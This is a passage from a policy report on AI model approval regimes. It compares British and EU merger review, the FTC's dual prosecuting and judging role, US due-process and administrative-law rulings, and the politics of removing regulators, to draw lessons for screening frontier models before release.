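These are good arguments for letting one office classify and evaluate models, but weaker ones for letting it also decide on a withdrawal or an interim ban, where a mistake is much more serious and the developer has fewer specific safeguards than it would against a fine. An independent agency could make those decisions with more distance from the commissioners. But since a 1958 judgment, the EU's courts have limited how much discretion the Commission or the legislature may give to outside bodies. The courts have since relaxed that limit, but an agency with full discretion to ban models might still exceed it, and the Commission might have to make the final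 decision.

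## Merger control in London and Brussels

Merger control is the closest existing parallel to screening AI models and then ruling on their release. In both the EU and Britain, a short first phase clears most deals and sends a few to a long second phase, which ends in a ruling. Since 1990 the European Commission has decided both which large mergers get a second phase and whether those mergers may go ahead. Britain also has one authority for mergers, but different people within it make the two decisions.

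### Britain's two phases

The UK government's *Refining Our Competition Regime* (2026) traces the British practice of having outsiders rule on mergers to a commission that Parliament set up in 1948 to look into monopolies. The commission began to consider mergers after a 1965 Act. By the early 2000s, the Office of Fair Trading chose which mergers to refer, and a separate body, the Competition Commission, ruled on them. In April 2014 the government merged the two into the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), but it left second-phase rulings to a panel of outsiders. The law bars the CMA's chair and chief executive from taking part in those rulings.

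According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), ministers described the independent panel in a 2011 consultation as a safeguard against confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits a view one already holds. They also thought that two stages, together with an appeal, helped to satisfy the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights.

In the first phase, a senior director of mergers decides whether there is a realistic prospect that the deal will substantially lessen competition. The law allows 40 working days. The average was 29 in 2025/26, according to Mondaq's *Q4 2026* (2026), but companies also spent an average of 57 working days in talks with the CMA before that period began. AI model reviews with a 30-day limit could also take longer in practice if officials decided when a submission was complete.

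A group of four people from a panel of 23 conducts the second phase of a UK merger review, according to The Global Legal Post's *United Kingdom*. They have 24 weeks, extendable by eight, to decide whether harm to competition is more likely than not. A finding of harm needs a two-thirds majority, which is three votes in a group of four, so two votes against it are enough to clear a deal.

The separation is incomplete because the first-phase official can also accept remedies, such as the sale of a factory, instead of referring a deal. Linklaters' *CMA Merger Outcomes* covers 50 mainstream cases from January 2024 to July 2025. The CMA referred eight of them to the second phase and settled another eight by accepting remedies in the first. In those eight settlements, the first-phase official in effect ruled on the deal without a panel member seeing it. An official who screened AI models would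 have the same power if they could clear a model on conditions.

Since 2025 companies have also had a statutory right to ask for a second phase without going through a full first phase or conceding that their deal is harmful. The broadband company Nexfibre did so in 2026, and the CMA accepted its request on 1 July. With such a request, as with an automatic threshold, the CMA can start the second phase having prejudged little about the deal.

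### What happens to the referred deals

The Law Society, the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales, has a table of second-phase outcomes that begins nine years before the CMA took over. Adding up its figures gives the following results before and after the change.

| Outcome of the second phase | Two separate bodies, 2005/06 to 2013/14 | CMA with a panel, 2014/15 to 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
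| Cleared without conditions | 41 (44%) | 35 (34%) |
| Allowed with remedies | 24 (26%) | 32 (31%) |
| Prohibited | 7 (7%) | 14 (14%) |
| Cancelled or abandoned | 22 (23%) | 22 (21%) |
| Total | 94 | 103 |

Since 2014, about a third of referred deals have gone through unchanged, so the panel clearly doesn't just confirm the staff's suspicions. But this is weaker evidence for having different people make the final decision than it seems, because the standard of proof also rises between the phases. An official who referred every deal with a realistic prospect of harm, and then ruled on those deals with an open mind, should also find some of them harmless.

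The fall from 44% to 34% is just as hard to interpret. The panel might have lost some independence when it joined the same organisation as the people who make the referrals, or the CMA might equally be settling more of the easier cases in the first phase, leaving the panel the harder ones. With around ten cases a year, a few unusual deals can also shift the percentages a lot.

About a fifth of referred deals never get a ruling. Some companies give up because the price of the deal has changed or their lenders won't wait, and others because they expect to lose. Referral therefore helps to end some deals that a panel might have cleared.

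### The "fresh pair of eyes"

British competition lawyers defend the panel by arguing that someone who had no part in the referral should look at the evidence again before the authority blocks a deal.

Their best recent example is the merger of two picture agencies, Getty Images and Shutterstock. According to Mondaq's *Q3 2026* (2026), the panel reversed the first-phase view of how much competition the agencies face from AI image generators, now and in the next few years. It allowed the deal in May 2026. But it also demanded broader remedies in the market for news pictures than the companies had first offered, so it was not simply more lenient. The same article concedes that a second phase exists to test the first one's findings with more time and evidence, and that a different kind of decision-maker might also have reversed the first-phase view.

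The panel also takes only a partly fresh look at a deal. Linklaters' *Thirty-first Platypus Post* notes that the case teams, the staff who gather and analyse the evidence, often move with a deal from the first phase to the second. Panel members decide independently, but they work largely from papers those staff prepare. Linklaters uses this to defend the panel, since busier decision-makers would rely on the case team even more. This overlap in staff also suggests that changing only the decision-makers leaves much of the first-phase view in place.

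The Spreadex case exposed this limit. A panel group ruled against Spreadex's purchase of Sporting Index, a rival betting firm. In merger cases the CMA gives the parties a summary, or "gist", of the evidence instead of the documents themselves, and this summary contained a mistake. According to Freshfields, the mistake came to light only when Spreadex appealed. Macfarlanes' *The year in UK mergers* records that the Competition Appeal Tribunal, the specialist court for these cases, sent the deal back to the CMA, which prohibited it again. A company with access to the documents might have caught the error that the panel missed.

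### The plan to replace the panel

In January 2026 the government proposed to abolish the panel and have committees of the CMA's Board make second-phase rulings instead. It argued that Board members answer to Parliament for the CMA's performance but cannot take part in some of its most important decisions, and that handing a case from one set of people to another slows it down. The CMA agreed in its response to the *Refining our Competition Regime* consultation, where it called the Board's exclusion a long-standing oddity and said the change would make decisions more consistent.

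The plan kept some separation. The senior staff on a committee would be different people from those who had made the referral, and at least as senior. At least half of each committee would be non-executive directors or outside experts, and a finding of harm would still need two-thirds of the votes. On a committee of four with two staff members, the staff would need at least one other vote to block a deal. The CMA also promised rules against confirmation bias, but it would write those rules itself and could presumably rewrite them.

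Freshfields argued that this was not enough. It doubted that Board members would have time to master a complicated file, and it worried about political pressure because the government had recently removed the CMA's chair. Frontier Economics' *Tough on mergers, or just misunderstood?* describes how Marcus Bokkerink left that post in January 2025, as ministers signalled that they wanted an approach closer to their growth agenda, and how Doug Gurr, a former Amazon executive, replaced him. Ministers could also influence the panel, because the business secretary appoints its members as well as the Board's. But panel members do not run the CMA, so they have less reason to think about its standing with the government when they decide a case.

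If the panel had to be removed, both law firms wanted three protections in its place: access to the CMA's file, a stronger official to protect the parties' rights, and an appeal in which the tribunal could decide whether the CMA was right, not just whether it had acted lawfully and rationally. Freshfields cited the European Commission as an example for the first two.

Neither side is neutral. Both firms advise merging companies, which benefit from every extra hurdle the CMA faces, and the CMA's leaders would gain power from the reform. Not all the lawyers agreed. Hulsmann (2026), in *UK Government Sets Out CMA Reform Agenda*, expected only a modest effect, since the CMA has just a handful of second-phase cases a year. She added that the panel makes Britain an international outlier and that the reform would bring it closer to the Commission's model.

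The government included the reform in the King's Speech, its list of planned laws, in May 2026. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* took this as confirmation that ministers meant to proceed. Britain then changed prime minister in July. Travers Smith's *UK Competition Reform Not A Priority For Burnham* (2026), published on 10 November, cites government sources in reporting that the bill appears to have been shelved. The firm attributes this to new priorities and doubts that the critics had much influence. The UK government's *Refining our competition regime* web page still listed the responses as under analysis at the end of October, and for now the panel continues to rule on mergers.

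### Brussels keeps both phases

The Commission's competition department handles a merger from beginning to end, often with much the same case team. The commissioner for competition decides whether to open a second phase, and all the commissioners together adopt the final ruling.

The Commission opens a second phase if the deal raises "serious doubts". To prohibit the deal, it must find that the deal would significantly impede effective competition. A 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice made clear that the Commission must show this is more likely than not. The first phase lasts 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer remedies. The second lasts 90 working days and can be extended to 125, and the Commission can pause the deadline if the companies are slow to supply information. The companies may not complete the deal during the review. If the Commission misses its deadline, the deal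 is treated as cleared, so the authority bears the consequences of delay, as it would for AI models under Gottheimer's American AI Security Act.

In 2002 the Commission lost three merger cases in less than five months. It had never before lost a case over a merger it had prohibited.

The first concerned the British tour operator Airtours, which the Commission had stopped from buying its rival First Choice in 1999. The Commission feared that the three big operators left in the market would quietly limit the number of package holidays on sale and so keep prices up. On 6 June 2002 the EU's lower court annulled the prohibition because the Commission had not proved that this would happen.

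On 22 October the court annulled the Commission's prohibition of a merger between Schneider and Legrand, two French makers of electrical equipment. It found serious errors in the Commission's analysis of markets outside France. The Commission had also relied in its final decision on an objection that it had not clearly raised with Schneider beforehand, so Schneider had no proper chance to answer it or offer a remedy.

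Three days later Tetra Laval won as well. Tetra Laval, the leading maker of drinks cartons, had bought Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission predicted that Tetra Laval would use its strength in cartons to push customers towards Sidel's machines. The court thought the evidence for this was too weak, and the Court of Justice largely agreed in 2005.

In the three judgments, the court criticised weak evidence and, in Schneider's case, an unfair procedure, but it never found that officials had been biased. Officials might well make such mistakes because they had grown attached to a theory, but also because they were short of time or economists. Still, many critics blamed the mistakes on having the same people investigate a merger, draw up the objections and, in practice, write the ruling.

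The Commission kept both phases and added internal checks. From 2003 a panel of experienced officials from outside the case team reviewed the team's conclusions in second-phase cases. The Commission also appointed a chief economist, whose staff examine the economic evidence and who can advise against the case team. The third check is the hearing officer, who presides over the oral hearing and settles disputes about access to documents. The post dates from 1982. The Commission moved it out of the competition department in 2001 and widened its powers in 2011.

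All these checks have limits. The reviewing officials come from the same department as the case team and cannot overrule anyone, and the companies do not see the officials' conclusions. The hearing officer does not decide whether a merger is harmful.

The checks did not prevent another embarrassing defeat. In January 2013 the Commission prohibited the American parcel company UPS from buying its Dutch rival TNT. Part of its case rested on a statistical model of how the deal would affect prices, and it had changed the model without showing UPS the final version. The court annulled the prohibition in 2017, but by then FedEx had bought TNT, so UPS could no longer buy it. Better economists had not solved the problem, because the Commission had again used evidence that the company had no chance to answer.

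### Which design decides better?

The two systems compare as follows.

| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who opens the second phase | A senior CMA official | The competition commissioner |
| Who rules | A group of independent panel members | All the commissioners |
| First phase | 40 working days | 25 working days, or 35 with remedies |
| Second phase | 24 weeks, or up to 32 | 90 working days (18 weeks), or up to 125 (25 weeks) |
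| Deals that reach the second phase | 4 of the 39 investigated in 2025 | About 2 or 3 in every 100 notified |
| Prohibited or abandoned, 2020 to 2024 | 16% of investigations | 2% of investigations |

The Commission's legal time limits are shorter than Britain's, which fits the British government's complaint about the handover between phases. But companies with difficult deals often spend months in talks with the Commission before they formally notify, so the actual gap is smaller than the limits suggest.

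The referral rates mostly reflect which deals each authority reviews. Companies must notify the Commission of every deal above certain turnover thresholds, and most of those deals are harmless. Notification in Britain is voluntary, so the CMA monitors the market and formally investigates only deals that might be a problem. According to its *Annual merger investigation outcomes* (2026), the CMA considered 881 mergers in 2025, investigated 39 and took four to the second phase. It therefore referred 10% of the deals it investigated but less than 0.5% of those it considered. An AI regulator could likewise make its referral rate look high or low by choosing the stage at which it starts counting cases.

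Frontier Economics' figure for the share of deals that fail has the same flaw. The two authorities also review different kinds of deals. The consultancy Compass Lexecon (2026) notes that purchases of companies with small revenues, including "killer acquisitions" in which a large company buys a young rival to get rid of it, usually fall below the Commission's thresholds but within the CMA's reach.

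Policy can also change the results while the design stays the same. Another Compass Lexecon (2026) analysis found fewer significant merger outcomes at the CMA in 2025 than in any of the previous 20 years, and the level of merger activity did not explain the drop. The panel was in place throughout, but the people who choose cases had become more cautious, and the panel can rule only on the deals they refer to it.

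The two authorities occasionally examine the same deal. In April 2023 a CMA panel group blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, and in May the Commission allowed it. Both saw a risk to competition in cloud gaming, but the Commission accepted Microsoft's promises to license its games to rival services, while the CMA group did not trust such promises to work. The CMA let the deal through in October, after Microsoft agreed to sell the cloud rights outside Europe to another company. The authorities disagreed about remedies, and the number of decision-makers in each system does not seem to show which was right.

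Success in court is limited evidence that either authority decides mergers well, even though the judges are independent of both. The CMA has a good record, and when the tribunal has sent cases back, as with Spreadex and with Facebook's purchase of the image library Giphy, the CMA has sometimes reached the same result again. The Commission has won most of its merger cases since 2002. But few companies appeal, because a deal seldom survives the wait, and those that do appeal are not typical. Judges in both systems also leave the authority room for judgment. A cautious authority that blocks only the most obvious cases will also win more often, whoever makes its decisions.

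Knowing which design decides better requires knowing what would have happened to prices and products if each ruling had gone the other way. Economists can study mergers that went ahead, but nobody can observe the effects of one that an authority blocked. The figures are consistent with the view that fresh decision-makers help, but they don't prove it, let alone show that a body with both roles must do badly.

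### Where the parallel with AI fails

An authority can often undo a merger, though this is expensive. The CMA can generally open an investigation up to four months after a deal closes and becomes public, and can then order the buyer to sell. Of the 50 British cases that Linklaters counted, eight were already complete when the first phase began. Meta, Facebook's parent company, bought Giphy in 2020 for more than $300 million and sold it for $53 million after the CMA's ruling.

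Unlike a merger, the release of an AI model cannot be undone once its weights are public. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can copy them and run the model on their own machines, and an order to the developer would not reach those copies. A developer can withdraw a model within hours if it stays on the developer's own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, though this cannot reverse harm that users have already done. The comparison with mergers therefore works tolerably for closed models but badly for open ones. A default rule like the Commission's, under which a missed deadline means clearance, would be much riskier for models that could never be recalled.

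AI reviewers would also have to work in weeks, whereas merging companies can often hold a deal together for a year. New decision-makers need time to learn the case, and this would take up a larger share of a shorter review.

Members of an outside panel on AI would also find the evidence harder to judge for themselves. A merger panel reads emails, sales figures and customers' replies, which an experienced lawyer or business person can follow. The main evidence about a frontier model is test results, and judging them requires knowing how the tests could have gone wrong. The AI panel would therefore depend heavily on the people who ran the tests. If those people had also recommended the referral, the panel would receive much of their first view along with the results.

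## The Federal Trade Commission and the American law on charging and judging

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer-protection law, has a more visible dual role than either merger authority. Its commissioners vote to bring a case and later hear the appeal in it. Companies have complained about this for decades, and their lawsuits produced much of the American law on when officials may judge a case they started. A few researchers have tried to measure whether such officials favour their own side.

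### From "reason to believe" to a final order

According to the FTC (2025), its staff first investigate a company, usually in private. If the commissioners have "reason to believe" that the company has broken the law, they may vote to issue a complaint. Staff lawyers then prosecute the case before an administrative law judge, an agency official who runs a hearing much like a trial. The judge makes findings and proposes either an order against the company or a dismissal. On appeal, the commissioners read new briefs, hear oral argument and issue the final decision, which the company can challenge in a federal court of appeals.

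The administrative law judge rules between the commissioners' two votes, but under a rule change by the FTC (2023), the judge's decision is only a recommendation. The commissioners review every recommendation automatically and can substitute their own findings of fact, according to National Law Review's *FTC Modifies Role of Administrative Judges Amid Heightened Agency Scrutiny*.

"Reason to believe" is a low standard, comparable to the "realistic prospect" standard the CMA uses to refer a merger. In a 2012 speech published by the FTC, an official defended it as the kind of standard prosecutors use, and added that the vote typically follows at least six months of investigation. An investigation that long should weed out weak cases, but it also means the commissioners may be familiar with their staff's evidence before any judge has heard the company's witnesses.

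Merger review is the part of the FTC's work closest to approving a model before release, and the commissioners now leave the ruling to a judge. Companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department of large deals and then wait. Either agency can extend the wait by issuing a "second request" for information, which works much like a referral. The FTC used to challenge a merger in its own hearing while asking a federal court to freeze the deal. *US FTC chairman commits to bringing deal challenges only in federal courts* (Kowarski, 2026) reported that the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had given up the in-house hearings. Ferguson calls court-only challenges "the new norm", according to ION Analytics, and in August a New York judge blocked a merger between Henkel and A-Paint in such a case. A later chairman could reverse the policy, since the law still allows in-house hearings.

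### What *Withrow v. Larkin* allows

The Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law, which includes a fair tribunal. The Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) is the leading decision on whether an agency that investigated a case can also be that tribunal.

Duane Larkin was a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee. Wisconsin's medical examining board, a group of practising physicians, held a closed hearing to investigate him. The board suspected that he had worked under another name, let an unlicensed doctor perform abortions at his clinic and split fees. His lawyer could attend but could not cross-examine witnesses. The board then announced a second hearing to decide whether to suspend Larkin's licence. A federal district court stopped that hearing because the board would be ruling on charges that came out of its own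 investigation. The board instead formally found probable cause to think he had broken the law, and sent its findings to the district attorney.

The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the board. Officials who judge cases are given a "presumption of honesty and integrity", and a challenger has to show that, on a realistic view of human psychology, the risk of bias is too high to tolerate. It is not enough to show that the officials also investigated the case. The justices noted that a judge who signs an arrest warrant may later preside over the trial. They also relied on a 1948 case in which the FTC had told Congress and the president that the cement industry's pricing system was illegal, and then judged the industry's members. The Court had allowed this in 1948 because the companies could present evidence and cross-examine witnesses at the hearing.

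The opinion's central point is that a charge and a ruling have "different bases and purposes". If the board had cleared Larkin after a full hearing, it would not have been admitting a mistake, because it would have known more by then. This reasoning suits a well-designed AI screen, in which an official refers a model for review on a low standard and rules on its release on a higher one. It suits Romney's 2024 bill less well, because the bill set no standard for opening a review. Nobody could have said how far a decision to open one already implied that the model was dangerous.

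The Court said the presumption of honesty can fail, for example when a decision-maker has a financial interest in the result or has been personally abused by a party. In an earlier case, *In re Murchison*, a Michigan judge questioned witnesses in secret, charged two of them with contempt and convicted them himself, partly on his own impression of what had happened in the room. The Court overturned those convictions. In Larkin's case, it would also have been troubled if the board's first view had in practice ruled out a fair hearing later.

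The rule on financial interest could matter for an industry-run AI regulator. Two years before *Withrow*, the Court agreed that Alabama's board of optometrists could not judge a group of competitors, because all its members were in private practice and might gain customers by driving those competitors out. A panel of AI executives that ruled on a rival's model would invite the same objection.

A footnote in *Withrow* treats officials' review of their own earlier decisions as a separate situation. The Court had required a new decision-maker for such reviews in parole and probation cases, and it noted that the Wisconsin board never had to review its own decisions. Yet the same opinion lets officials decide a case again after a court has reversed them. Under the 2024 bill, the Under Secretary would reconsider a prohibition that he or she had issued. That re-review falls somewhere between the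 two situations, and a developer would have a respectable argument against it.

*Withrow* sets a minimum, and legislators can demand more. The justices said the objection to combining investigation and judging was "substantial", but left Congress and the states to decide how much separation each agency needs. Wisconsin's board had already changed its procedure so that one member investigated each new case and the others stayed out of the investigation. Some scholars think the minimum is too low. Redish and McCall (2018) argue that an independent, neutral adjudicator is by far the most important requirement of fair procedure. On that view, a good hearing cannot make up for a judge with a stake in the charge.

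### Two officials who went too far

In 1967 the FTC accused the Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools in Washington of deceptive advertising. A hearing examiner (the older name for an administrative law judge) decided to dismiss the charges, and the FTC's staff appealed to the commissioners. While the appeal was pending, the chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, gave a speech criticising newspapers for accepting misleading advertisements. One of his examples was an offer to turn readers into airline hostesses through a charm school. The commissioners, including Dixon, then overruled the examiner on several of the charges.

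In *Cinderella v. FTC* (1970), the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the FTC's decision and told the commission to reconsider the case without Dixon. The test was whether a disinterested observer could conclude that an official had to some extent judged the facts before hearing the case. Dixon failed it because of his speech, not because he had helped bring the charges. Two years earlier, the same court had refused to stop the FTC from announcing its charges against the school in a press release. The head of an AI regulator could fail the same test by giving a single interview about a model still under review.

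*Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) concerned a more serious conflict. In 1984 Terrance Williams, aged 18, killed a man in Philadelphia. When Williams was prosecuted, the city's district attorney, Ronald Castille, gave the prosecutor written approval to seek the death penalty. Nearly thirty years after the killing, a lower court found that the prosecution had hidden evidence and set aside the death sentence. By then Castille was chief justice of Pennsylvania. He refused to withdraw from the case and joined his colleagues in restoring the sentence.

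The US Supreme Court held by five votes to three that Castille should not have taken part, according to the judgment on FindLaw. A judge may not sit in a case after having "significant, personal involvement" as a prosecutor in a critical decision in it. It made no difference that Castille was one of six judges and that his vote was not decisive, since he could have influenced the others. The majority feared that a former prosecutor might be "psychologically wedded" to an earlier position, a phrase it took from *Withrow*, where the Court had found the same danger tolerable.

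The Court did not discuss whether *Williams* applies to agencies. If it does, the two decisions are hard to reconcile. Andrew Vollmer, a law professor and former official of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), argued that it should apply in *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). He would bar any commissioner who had voted for the charges from judging them, but would let the agency keep both charging and judging. He thinks the SEC could manage this because its members change often and a few can decide a case without the rest.

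Recusal would be harder in an AI office with one head. If the Under Secretary in the 2024 bill had to step aside after opening a review, nobody else in the office would have had the power to rule. American courts have an old "rule of necessity" for this situation, which lets a disqualified judge sit if the case could not otherwise be heard. A developer with a good objection would then have no remedy. Vollmer's argument is also weaker for an ordinary referral than for a formal charge, because a request for a closer look does not accuse anyone. It applies better to an emergency order, because the official has by then declared the model dangerous.

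### The exception for first licences

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law for federal agencies, is stricter than *Withrow*. Under its section 554(d), as numbered in the U.S. Code, an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide it or advise those who do, except as a witness or lawyer in public proceedings. The person who runs the hearing may not work under the investigators. These rules do not apply to the heads of an agency, which is why FTC commissioners can vote both to bring a case and to decide it. They also do not apply to disputes about the rates and practices of public utilities, or to "applications for initial licenses".

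The approval of an AI model would very probably count as a licence, because the definition in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* includes an agency's "approval" or any "other form of permission". A developer that asked to release a new model would be applying for an initial licence. The official who referred the model could therefore run the tests, write the report and draft the ruling, unless Congress provided otherwise in the AI statute. Section 557 of the U.S. Code also relaxes the procedure for initial licences. It lets an agency that did not hear the evidence itself issue a tentative decision without first getting a recommendation from the person who ran the hearing.

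Congress made this exception because it thought that granting a first licence was closer to making policy than to putting someone on trial. An applicant for a power-plant licence has done nothing wrong, and the agency's engineers are the people best able to explain whether the design is safe. Much of this holds for AI, where the few experts who have tested a model may be the only ones who understand the results. The argument is weaker when those experts also made the referral and have a position to defend, and when a refusal could harm the developer more than most punishments would.

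The ban on investigators could apply when a regulator suspends or revokes an approval, because neither action is an application for an initial licence. A developer might therefore get a more detached decision about recalling a model than about releasing it. The Act does not define "initial", so a regulator could treat an update either as a new model that needs an initial licence or as an amendment to the developer's existing licence.

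Section 554's protections apply only if another statute requires the agency to decide on the record after a hearing. Without such a requirement, a bill that let an official "initiate a review", as Romney's did, would probably not trigger them. The section also excludes decisions that rest solely on tests. That might cover a refusal based on one failed benchmark, but a judgment that the safeguards were inadequate would be hard to describe that way. Another exclusion, for the conduct of military or foreign affairs, could become important if Congress had the NSA make the ruling, since the NSA is part of the Department of War.

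*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal risks of approving AI models, rates the due process concerns as "negligible". It still advises regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. That advice is sensible because due process protects liberty and property a person already has, such as Larkin's licence. A developer waiting for its first approval might have no right to it, especially under a statute that gave the regulator wide discretion, and the Constitution would then offer the developer little help against a biased official.

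### Does the commission favour its own staff?

None of these rulings establishes how often officials with both jobs prejudge a case. Richard Posner, later a federal judge, tried to find out in *The Behavior of Administrative Agencies* (1972) by studying the National Labor Relations Board, which decides complaints of unfair conduct by employers and unions. Until 1947 the board controlled both the prosecution and the ruling. Congress then gave the prosecution to a general counsel whom the president appoints and the board cannot direct. If the members had favoured their own complaints, they should have dismissed a larger share once someone else chose which complaints to bring. Posner compared the dismissal rates before and after the change and found no support for this prediction.

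A before-and-after comparison of this agency is hard to interpret because the same law changed much else. It created new offences for unions and enlarged the board from three members to five. The general counsel may also have chosen stronger or weaker cases than the board would have. If the counsel brought stronger cases as the board became more impartial, the two effects on the dismissal rate could have cancelled out.

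Joshua Wright drew the opposite conclusion from a simpler count, which he publicised while serving as an FTC commissioner from 2013. He reported that in appeals from administrative law judges over almost twenty years, the commissioners had upheld every decision in their staff's favour and reversed every decision against the staff. Wright contrasted this with antitrust appeals from ordinary federal courts, in which plaintiffs win about half the time. An appeals court later remarked that even the 1972 Miami Dolphins, an American football team that won all its games, would envy the FTC's record.

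Maureen Ohlhausen, who served alongside Wright, answered this criticism in a 2016 article. Like other defenders of the FTC, she argued that the commissioners win because they select strong cases, and that the courts of appeals mostly agree with their rulings. The six months of investigation before a vote make it plausible that the cases are strong. But companies with weak defences tend to settle, which should leave the closer cases for the hearing.

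To see how much selection would have to explain, suppose that unbiased commissioners decide a hypothetical 20 unrelated cases and that the staff deserve to win each one with probability *p*. The chance that the staff win all 20 is then *p*²⁰.

| Chance that the staff deserve to win each case | Chance of winning all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Selection can therefore produce a perfect record without bias, but only if almost every case is very strong. The administrative law judges evidently did not find the cases that strong, since they had ruled against the staff in some of them.

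Courts have upheld some of these reversals and set aside others. The commissioners overruled a judge's dismissal in a case about a drug-patent settlement by Schering-Plough and in another about the memory-chip designer Rambus. Courts of appeals set aside both rulings, in 2005 and 2008. The commissioners also overruled dismissals in cases against Realcomp, a property-listing service in Michigan, and the drug maker Impax, and the courts upheld those rulings in 2011 and 2021. Four examples cannot settle the question, but they suggest that some of the reversals Wright counted were sound and others were not.

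Agreement from the courts is also not strong enough evidence for Ohlhausen's argument. A court of appeals must accept the commissioners' findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, so it may uphold a ruling it would not have made. In a 2013 article, Wright and Angela Diveley compared the FTC with generalist federal judges using appeals and reversals. They found that the FTC did no better in antitrust cases, and probably did worse, despite its expertise. The comparison is imperfect, because the FTC may bring more novel cases than private plaintiffs do.

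Wright's count is also weak proof of prejudgment because years can pass between a complaint and the final ruling, and some of the commissioners who voted for the complaint may have left by then. If their successors rule for the staff just as reliably, a wish to defend an earlier vote cannot explain their rulings. Loyalty to the agency or a shared view of the law would be a better explanation, and Vollmer's rule would change neither of these. The count also covers only companies that the FTC charged, so an agency that was too lenient in choosing its cases could have the same perfect record.

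### Earlier lawsuits and fewer in-house fines

Since 2023 the Supreme Court has made it easier to challenge agencies that both prosecute and judge, without overruling *Withrow*. The first case came from Axon, a maker of police body cameras and Tasers, after the FTC objected to its purchase of a rival. Axon argued in federal district court, among other things, that no agency may do both jobs. The lower courts told it to finish the FTC's procedure first.

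In *Axon v. FTC* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed the lawsuit to proceed at once because, if the agency's structure was unconstitutional, the hearing itself would do harm that a later appeal could not undo. The justices did not decide whether the structure was unconstitutional, and the FTC dropped its case a few months later. An AI developer could similarly challenge a new regulator's design as soon as proceedings began, but it would have to wait for a final decision before complaining that reviewers had misread a test. With a 30-day review, that decision would probably come before any court ruling on the regulator's design, unless a judge suspended the review.

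*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) limited an agency's power to punish a company it finds guilty. The SEC had imposed a civil penalty for securities fraud after its own hearing. As the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains, the Supreme Court held that the accused had a right to a jury, because the penalty was a punishment and the charge closely resembled traditional fraud. In June 2026 the Court limited that ruling, upholding about $196 million in penalties that the Federal Communications Commission had ordered four phone companies to pay over their handling of customers' location data. Those orders are not binding until the Justice Department wins a jury trial that considers the case afresh.

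In March 2026 a federal appeals court applied *Jarkesy* to the FTC. The software company Intuit had advertised a tax product as free although most taxpayers did not qualify for it. The FTC first asked a court in California for a preliminary injunction. When the court refused, the FTC dropped the lawsuit, brought the case before its own administrative law judge and won an order against Intuit. Judge Jones (2026), in *Intuit v. Federal Trade Commission*, held that a claim of deceptive advertising is too close to traditional fraud for an agency to decide, and cancelled the order.

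That judgment covers only deceptive advertising, and courts in other parts of the country need not follow it. But in *Fifth Circuit Holds That the FTC Cannot Use Administrative Adjudication* (2026), Covington expects companies to try the argument on other kinds of claim. One of the three judges, James Ho, wrote separately to criticise the combination of prosecuting and judging in general. He called the FTC a "monster" that would have troubled the country's founders, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Fifth Circuit Holds Deceptive Advertising Claims Must Be Adjudicated in Federal Court* (2026).

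The approval of AI models is less open to legal challenge. Jones listed decisions about government permits among the matters that agencies may traditionally decide, and refusing to let a developer release a model looks more like denying a permit than like holding a fraud trial. Fines are more open to challenge. A court might uphold a penalty for releasing an unapproved model, since no such offence existed in the eighteenth century, but Congress could avoid the argument by having courts decide on fines.

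The three kinds of decision would probably work out as follows under present law.

| Decision about a model | Must investigators stay out of the ruling? | Who can decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a first approval | No, unless the AI statute requires it | The agency, with court review |
| Withdraw an approval | Yes, if a statute requires a hearing on the record; agency heads are exempt | The agency, with court review |
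| Fine the developer | The same as for a withdrawal | Safest in a court with a jury |

### After *Trump v. Slaughter*

For ninety years Congress could protect the members of bodies like the FTC from dismissal without good cause. The Supreme Court ended this protection on 29 June 2026, the day before Lutnick lifted his restrictions on Fable 5. President Trump had removed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC, and six of the nine justices held that he could do so without giving a reason. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority counted deciding cases in-house as executive power, along with issuing regulations and suing companies, and whoever exercises that power must answer to the president.

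This removes one of the better safeguards against political control, an independent body whose leaders can't be dismissed for their decisions. Congress can probably no longer give that protection to the heads of an AI regulator with power over releases. Rasser proposes fixed terms for the leaders of CAISI, but these would not prevent a president from dismissing them early.

The position of administrative law judges is less certain, because the Court left open how far Congress may protect more junior officials. Barnett's *Regulating Impartiality in Agency Adjudication*, written before this decision, explains that a superior who can dismiss judges at will can press them to decide a case in a particular way, which endangers the impartiality that due process requires. But protecting the judges limits the president's control of the executive branch. A developer that had offended the White House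 would care more about whether the judges were protected from dismissal than about whether its reviewers had also made the referral.

Splitting the jobs between two bodies might restore some independence. The majority held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties". A body that only tested models and published its findings might not fit that description, and Congress could then try to protect its staff. The argument would be weaker if the body could also order developers to hand over their models, and the Court declined to say where executive power ends.

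Congress also has more ordinary tools. The Congressional Research Service suggests a quorum, or a rule that some decisions need more than a simple majority, so that at least one member from the other party has to agree. But a president could dismiss that member. If the law counted empty seats as votes against action, the dismissal would gain the president nothing, but a few vacancies could stop the regulator from blocking a dangerous model. Giving the ruling to a federal court, as Anthropic's October draft does, avoids this problem because federal judges serve for life and the president cannot remove them.

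## How the Food and Drug Administration sorts and approves medical devices

In May 2026, four weeks before President Trump signed his order on frontier models, White House adviser Kevin Hassett suggested a much stricter scheme. Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, wanted developers to prove new AI models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The White House soon backed away from the comparison with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). On the day of the signing, its AI adviser David Sacks answered fears of an "FDA for AI" by pointing out that the order forbids new licensing, as NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reported.

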